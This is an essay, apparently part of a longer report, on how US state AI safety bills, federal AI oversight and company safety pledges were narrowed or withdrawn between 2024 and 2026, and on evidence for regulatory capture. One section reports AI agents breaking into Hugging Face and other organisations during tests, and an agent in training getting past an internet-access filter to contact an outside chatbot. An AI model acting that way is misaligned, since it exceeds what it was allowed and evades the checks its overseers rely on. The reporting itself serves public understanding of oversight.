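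Supporters of the withdrawal could point to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or a refused loan. People with those complaints must rely on other laws, such as national rules against discrimination.

Withdrawing the directive was also much easier than postponing the AI Act. The postponement took more than seven months and needed the approval of both Parliament and the Council. The Commission could withdraw its own unadopted proposal without a vote in either.

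## How are AI safety bills stopped or narrowed before they become law?

An American governor can stop a bill almost as easily as the Commission withdrew its liability directive, because a governor can veto it alone and legislators seldom override vetoes. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in five states wrote bills that would have bound frontier developers and passed most of them by wide margins. The bills lost most of their content in negotiations with governors and trade groups, and Utah's bill stalled after a letter from the White House.

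### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to take safety precautions before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

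Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 to reduce opposition. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments dropped a planned new regulator and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", so a company that had acted sensibly would not be at fault just because its model caused harm. A few amendments strengthened the bill, such as one requiring developers to publish safety plans and audit reports.

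The amendments partly won over Anthropic, which had suggested several of them. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI remained opposed and asked for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

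Eight California Democrats in Congress also wrote to Newsom about their concerns. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the speaker of the state Assembly that even the amended bill should not pass. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

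His first objection was a reason to broaden the bill, and the bill already let an agency update which models it covered. His second objection applies better to hiring software than to catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot. A supporter replied on the blog thezvi that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

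### Who answers for a modified model?

The most serious objection to SB 1047 concerned *open models*, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and retrain them. According to Maginative (2024), critics feared that these developers would be liable for harmful changes other people made. For example, if a company published a model that refuses to help with weapons, a stranger could spend $50,000 retraining it to help, and the company could not supervise the stranger or recall the copy. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that developers would keep their models closed in response, which would make the models harder for outsiders to study and hurt small firms that build on them.

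The August amendments addressed part of this objection. Calvin explains that the company would have been liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, so it would not have been liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to retrain a model would have had no duties under the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to models that a developer directly controlled.

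These changes helped small companies that adapt open models more than they helped the large companies that release them. In the example above, the original company could still be liable if the retrained copy gave the attacker real help. That would be a heavy burden, but only that company can test the model before its release.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that researchers had not yet developed reliable safety tests and standards, and that Congress should regulate such risks. Anthropic agreed that the science was young, and concluded that the law should let companies write their own safety plans and give them strong reasons to make those plans work. It also doubted that Congress would act in time, and so far it has been right.

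### A narrower law a year later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. They published it in June 2025, and Wiener used it to shape a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model.

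Even this lighter bill shrank on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
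- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- They removed contractors, such as outside safety testers, from the whistleblower protections.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The last change could matter a great deal. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it leads to a death or injury, which is too late for a report to serve as a warning.

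SB 53 is also more open to Newsom's first objection than the bill he vetoed. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, pointed out that small companies can build powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Under SB 53, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a frontier model without publishing a safety plan. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that he cared more about how much it required of developers than about which developers it covered, although by then he also had the expert report he wanted.

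### New York rewrites a law after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later became a target of the AI industry's election spending. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated *chapter amendments* instead of vetoing the bill. MultiState (2025) explains that under this custom, the governor signs the original bill and legislators then pass a second one with the agreed changes. Legislators aren't legally required to pass the second bill, but no legislature has broken such an agreement. Hochul had used the method on about one in seven bills.

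A governor who negotiates this way avoids the embarrassment of a public veto. The main bargaining happens after the hearings and votes, so outsiders can't easily see who asked for which change. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed the cuts after lobbying from the technology industry.

Governor Hochul's opening offer on New York's frontier AI bill copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators refused it at first, then won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

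| | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers that spend above a set amount on computing power | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| When must they publish a safety plan? | Before releasing a model | Not necessarily before release |
| How soon must they report an incident? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| What is the maximum fine? | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
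| Is there a dedicated office? | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
| When does it apply? | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The deal cut the fines by 90 percent. It also postponed the law by more than nine months. The law would otherwise have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the later date gives regulators time to set up the new office and companies time to prepare.

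Using California's law as the model let Hochul answer the usual complaint that state rules differ. But New York could also have sought consistency by asking California to adopt its stricter terms. When a state copies the weakest law available, companies get the concessions they won in the first state without having to fight for them again. New York's legislators partly prevented this by keeping the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days.

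### One sentence to Utah

Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, was about as lenient as California's law. It used the same computing threshold and capped fines at $1 million, and a House committee approved it unanimously, PYMNTS reported.

On 12 February 2026 the White House sent a memo about Utah's HB 286 to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long. It opposes the bill "categorically" and calls it "unfixable" without giving a reason. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, officials also told Fiefia that no change would make the bill acceptable. He therefore could not negotiate by offering amendments, as Wiener had been able to do with his critics.

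Accounts differ on where the bill ended. Utah News Dispatch reported that the House had "circled" it, which puts a bill on hold, while Broadband Breakfast wrote that it died in the Senate.

The memo had no legal force. It probably worked because Utah's leaders belong to the president's party and had reasons to stay on good terms with him. The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom were also appealing to a governor of their own party, although Lofgren and Eshoo explained their objections at length. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports similar pressure on Republicans in Florida and says the threat to withhold broadband money made Virginia's legislators hold back on AI bills. Such pressure is weaker on politicians from the other party. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump's executive order against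 state AI laws.

Some Republican state lawmakers objected to the memo, writing in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills (Mintz, 2026). The White House had hinted in the executive order that it would spare state laws on child safety, and HB 286 included child-protection plans. The White House could have asked Fiefia to keep those plans and drop the rest of the bill.

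In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. The result suggests that a Republican could defy the White House on AI without losing his party's voters. It doesn't show that they wanted his bill, because voters weigh many issues in a primary.

### A veto request that came too late

In 2025, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, used a veto threat to stop SB 2, a broad AI bill, after it had passed the state Senate. Its successor, SB 5, contained more targeted duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes. CT Mirror reports that Lamont reached a deal on SB 5 with its lead author, Senator James Maroney. Lamont turned down CCIA's request to veto the bill in 2026.

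CCIA spoke against SB 5 at a hearing in March but did not ask for a veto until 7 May. By then both chambers had passed the bill, 32 to 4 and 131 to 17, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). The governor would have had to break his own agreement to veto it, and CCIA's warning about differing state rules gave him little reason to do so.

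His earlier threat had still helped opponents of AI regulation. Under SB 5, employers who use AI in hiring must tell people about it but need not assess its risks, and the law does not address algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). For frontier developers, the law mainly adds whistleblower protections, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026).

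### Illinois brings back the audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legislators based it on the California and New York laws and added yearly independent audits, starting on 1 January 2028, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), no other state requires this. Ten months before Pritzker signed the bill, California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 that would have started in 2030.

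Companies therefore have almost 18 months before the audits begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, but the disclosure and whistleblower duties start in 2027. That leaves opponents two more legislative sessions to seek another delay, and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would cancel the audits before the first one took place.

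### Is a narrow law better than a dead bill?

If a narrow law would prevent 40 percent as much harm as a strong one and has a 90 percent chance of passing, the strong bill is the better choice only when its own chance is above 36 percent. Sponsors can't know these numbers, but they can infer from a governor's veto threat that the strong bill's chance is low. By that reasoning, New York's legislators were probably right to accept Hochul's deal.

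The calculation leaves out how a bill affects later bills and people elsewhere. A failed bill can help a later one pass, as SB 1047 did for SB 53. A narrow law can also become a model for other states. Hochul used California's law to weaken a stricter bill in New York, and Illinois based a stronger bill on it. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the country's AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their three laws "essentially a national framework". People in Utah can read the safety plans that California's law requires companies to publish, although developers don't have to report incidents to a Utah agency.

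A narrow law protects people only if it changes what companies do. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It still supported SB 53, arguing that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 fines large developers that break their own safety plans, but it sets no minimum standard for those plans, and a developer can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

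The evidence from these states therefore supports passing a narrow law, as long as legislators keep trying to strengthen it. Illinois took less than a year to restore the audits that California had dropped. But neither SB 53 nor the laws modelled on it include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

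## How can oversight be dropped without passing a law?

Legislators would have to vote to repeal the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Much other AI oversight depends on one decision by a president, a cabinet secretary or a company's leadership, and whoever holds that position can reverse it. President Trump and his officials did so three times in the first half of 2025. AI companies have also rewritten their own safety policies.

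### An order and its unfinished rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and the AGORA policy database's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classes it as applying mainly to the government. But it also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to give the government their training plans, details of how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results.

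In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this a routine duty, with reports every quarter and 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. Officials did not have to repeal anything else, because a proposed rule is not legally binding. If Commerce had finished the rule, the new administration would probably have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review.

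In his own order on AI, signed three days later, Trump called the earlier policies "barriers to American AI innovation". He had promised the repeal during his campaign. Critics also doubted that Congress had meant a law about defence production to cover the routine supervision of commercial software. That objection is reasonable, but it is a better argument for asking Congress to pass a reporting law than for having no reports.

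In June 2026 Trump restored part of the safety review he had ended, signing an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to advanced models before releasing them. A draft from May had proposed 90 days of access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI. The version he signed asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That would be too short for a team that needs six weeks to find out how well a model can break into computer networks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

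### A chip rule two days from compliance

The AI Diffusion Rule was further along. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips, and of the weights of the most capable unpublished models, by sorting countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import, unless the buyer met security conditions.

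On 13 May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It said the formal notice and a replacement would come later. As a result, companies did not have to start complying two days later as planned, even though the rule had not yet been formally rescinded. Commerce could move this fast because Congress has exempted export controls from most court review and from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a rule.

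The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The complaint had some merit, because that tier, which faced caps on chips, included Poland and Switzerland. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the rule covered, had opposed it from the start, while Anthropic had supported it and suggested changes.

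The Diffusion Rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through third countries, and that problem remained. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply such chips to China. The Diffusion Rule had placed Singapore in the capped group. It might not have caught Megaspeed, but the government took eighteen months to address the rental loophole.

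### The AI Safety Institute under new names

The third case is an agency that still exists, but under a new name. Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, its standards agency, to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It was also given the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which has little to do with testing.

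Observers disagreed about how much the rebranding had changed the institute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also saw the old mission continuing under a new name. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, was more critical. She wrote that the old institute had promised to work with academics and civil society, while the new one was to be "industry's primary point of contact". She traced the problem to the Biden years, when the institute's planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

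The milder reading held up for about a year. The centre went on testing models and published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. Its independence then shrank in 2026 through a series of small decisions, none of which needed a vote:

- In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.
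- In May officials made the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- In July the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported. The head of NIST has run the centre since then.
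- In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told agencies to replace the word "artificial" where the law allowed.

CAISI still tests models before their release if the developer agrees. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, including teams for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological risks, and for the security of AI agents. None was hiring at the end of September 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put the annual budget at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says a $10 million loan spread over two years raises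 that to about $15 million a year. It also says the British equivalent has more than three times as many staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computing power.

One argument for bringing the work closer to the president is that a public report on how well a model can attack computer networks may help attackers. Another is that a centre the White House listens to may get more money. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that critics feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

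It is hard to prove either side right while the findings are secret. The administration has restrained AI companies when it wanted to. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the centre played only a small part in those decisions, which Transformer attributes largely to rivalry among the president's advisers. Outsiders could not tell how much the test results had mattered, and nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to act on them.

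### Money, people and guidance

The centre's troubles show how oversight can lapse without anyone revoking it, simply because an agency lacks money, leaders or instructions.

Oversight can weaken while the statute stays the same, so comparing versions of the text would not reveal the change. Suppose a law requires developers to report serious incidents "on a form prescribed by the Secretary". If the secretary never prescribes a form, a company can reasonably say that it has no way to report. If the form exists but Congress funds only two employees, they may need a year to read a month's reports. And if only the agency's director can open an investigation, the president can prevent investigations by leaving the post empty.

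Some gaps of this kind are unintentional. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because private companies pay far more. He supported giving the centre more resources. Budget cuts can also affect an AI agency that wasn't their target. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy responded to reports that the government would dismiss about 500 recently hired staff across all of NIST (*CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

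An empty post leaves no public record of a decision, so motive is hard to establish. It is more useful to ask whether officials fill the gap once somebody points it out. In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general agreed in court not to enforce the AI law for the time being, and a public document records that decision.

Congress can make an agency harder to neglect by writing it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte said in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved his bill to make CAISI permanent. The bill would provide $20 million a year, although Obernolte thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million. It would prevent a president from abolishing CAISI by memo, but would not force a president to appoint a good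 director or follow CAISI's advice.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Before any American state regulated frontier developers, the companies had published rules for themselves. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, Anthropic said it would pause training if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies.

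Such a policy is an oversight mechanism because it gives people a standard to hold the company to. If a developer promises to protect its weights against a certain kind of thief, an employee, a journalist or an investor can ask whether it has done so. Without the promise, the company can reply that it considers its security adequate.

But the company can change the standard without any outsider's agreement. At Anthropic the board approves changes after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI the leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. Both companies need billions of dollars from investors, who can take their money to a less cautious rival. A board that wants to keep a costly promise may still conclude that the company can't afford to.

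#### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic narrowed one of its own security standards eight days before first applying it. The third safety level in the company's policy requires strong protection against the theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic first applied the level on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

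Anthropic listed the amendment in the policy's public version history. Such insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, and a standard that a company can meet is more useful than one it only claims to meet. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the excluded group could be large, and objected to Anthropic weakening the standard just before the company had to meet it. A company that discovers a standard is unrealistic could instead announce that it will miss it, explain why, and say when it expects to comply. Outsiders would then learn about the shortfall before the release.

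#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping on its own "wouldn't actually help anyone". He argued that if a careful developer stops, careless ones will carry on and set the pace. The new policy relies more on disclosure, with regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

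Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he understood the reasoning but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is sound for one company but troubling when applied across the industry. If three developers have models of about equal ability, and each would pause only if it had a clear lead, none will pause, even if all three think the danger is serious and would gladly stop together. A conditional promise restrains companies less as the race gets closer. Only an agreement or a law that binds all three could solve this, so companies that accept Kaplan's argument have a reason to support such laws.

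#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI put a similar condition into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

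These conditions make the clause better than quietly weakening safeguards. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, strict limits on one product may protect nobody. But OpenAI decides for itself whether each condition is met, and the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival released a model that helps people write computer viruses and had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would count as more protective. A second model with weak safeguards could still help attackers whom the first had not reached, so preventing that harm would depend mostly on the check on added risk.

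### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work in 2026, when no law required it.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause, which covered training and testing its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

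Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cyber tests run by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against the view that companies will never give up an advantage for safety. Anthropic paused five months after dropping its pledge, so a policy's wording evidently doesn't determine what a company will do. OpenAI held back a product while its rivals were releasing theirs.

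These pauses are weaker evidence that companies can replace outside oversight. Each one followed a break-in or an escape, whereas Anthropic's old pledge was supposed to stop work before any harm occurred. The companies chose what to pause and when to restart, and the September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. They also had commercial reasons to pause, because few customers want an agent that attacks other companies, and they might not have paused if a model had been dangerous in a less embarrassing way.

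### The White House accord

The incidents also led to a joint promise by the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The five questions for comparing versions of a law also apply to a promise.

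| Question | The accord's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What must they do? | Monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking, and set up the other three layers |
| From when? | No deadline |
| Who checks? | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company, and the company's own board committee |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing under the accord itself |

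The accord has several strengths. It took effect without months of legislative bargaining, and it covers Meta and xAI as well as the companies that talk most about safety. Because all six companies made the same promise, none can easily complain that it alone bears the burden. The accord also includes an outside check, and Illinois is the only state to have put such a check into law.

But it leaves nearly all the details to the companies. It names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could pay for a six-month examination and another for a two-day review. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

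Nobody can sue a company just for breaking the accord, although ordinary law might offer an indirect route. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the text, which states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception, as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under state law, and shareholders of the listed companies might claim that the company had misled them. All of these routes depend on a false statement, so they would not apply to a company that hired a lenient auditor and accurately described the result.

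The accord has no penalty for leaving, so a signatory that found the audits too expensive could stop doing them. The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could set a deadline for the first audit and a minimum standard for auditors, and would still bind a company that changed its mind.

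## How strong is the evidence of regulatory capture in AI policy?

The main studies of AI policy document a lot of industry influence, but none proves capture. Capture is harder to show than influence because it also requires that the industry caused a change in policy and that the change left the public worse off.

### What counts as capture?

George Stigler saw regulation as something an industry obtains with votes and money. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". In his example, railways obtained state limits on the weight of competing trucks.

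According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture more widely in a 2006 review of the research, as any way in which special interests influence what the state does. That would include a hospital persuading an agency to drop an unworkable rule, so a researcher using this definition will find capture almost everywhere.

Companies can also influence officials without offering them anything. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described *information capture*, in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. Suppose companies send an agency's three engineers 4,000 pages about a draft rule, and a consumer group sends 60. If each engineer reads 50 pages a day, the team needs about 27 working days to read the companies' pages and less than half a day to read the consumer group's. The engineers will probably end up thinking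 about the rule in the companies' terms.

James Kwak, another legal scholar, described how *cultural capture* affected financial regulation in the years before the 2008 crash. Regulators can come to share an industry's outlook because they see its members as people like themselves, admire their status or know them socially. Nobody has to lie to the regulators or pay them, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

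Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguished two kinds of regulatory capture by their effect on the rules. In the first, an industry obtains rules that keep rivals out, as the railways Stigler described did. In the second, *corrosive capture*, an industry weakens the rules that apply to itself. People who accuse AI companies of capturing policy usually mean corrosive capture.

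Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without regulation, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful. Even if AI companies caused the cuts to New York's RAISE Act, that would be weak capture, because the state still gets reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

### Three things to prove

Carpenter set a standard of proof in the same book. Someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

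1. What the public interest was, stated clearly enough for other people to dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. That the industry acted to bring about the move, and that its actions plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

Suppose a legislature drops an audit requirement that companies disliked. The change suits the companies, but the public may have lost nothing if there were no competent auditors to hire. And if the governor had already promised to veto any bill that required audits, the companies' lobbying may have made no difference.

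In some American cases, there is good evidence that opposition caused a policy to change. When California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 and cut its fines, a state Assembly committee recorded that they did so "to address opposition concerns", which is close to an admission that opponents caused the changes. It is harder to tell whether the changes left the public worse off, because Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and might have vetoed SB 53 too without them.

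In Colorado, by contrast, the public clearly lost out, judged by the original Act's aims, but the governor's early doubts about the Act, rather than regulatory capture, may explain the loss.

### Seventeen interviews

A lot of lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy about it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics, think-tank staff and current or former congressional aides. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

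Experts cited *agenda-setting*, which means influencing what problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel in 15 of the interviews, more than any other. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. One expert described companies that told officials the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Another thought some politicians repeat executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

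Even so, most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried that it would be, and that the result would be weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that capture had already happened.

Some of the agreement in these counts may come from the interviewer showing people a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. The sample was small and not random. The interviews also took place before Colorado passed its AI Act and before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so they are not evidence about what happened to either.

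### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture in 100 news articles. It sorts possible tactics into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and checks which ones appear in the articles. The sample consists of 25 articles drawn at random from a set that experts had collected and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act.

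They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 of the Reuters articles. Almost half of the 100 articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the "revolving door" between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The experts' articles were about capture to begin with. Reuters may also underreport lobbying, because private conversations seldom make the news.

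The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They then discussed the differences and agreed on a final list, which is a reasonable method, but another team might have ended up with quite a different list.

I would call some of the 27 mechanisms something other than capture.

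The list includes companies that break or stretch copyright and privacy laws (which is non-compliance), companies that exaggerate what their products can do, and governments that repeat the industry's arguments. A minister who reached the same view independently could look the same as one a company had persuaded.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they also state that their results cannot show whether these tactics changed any rule.

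### Why neither method can show cause

An expert or journalist may know that a company's lobbyist met a senator in March and that the senator weakened a bill in April, but neither can tell what the senator would have done without the meeting.

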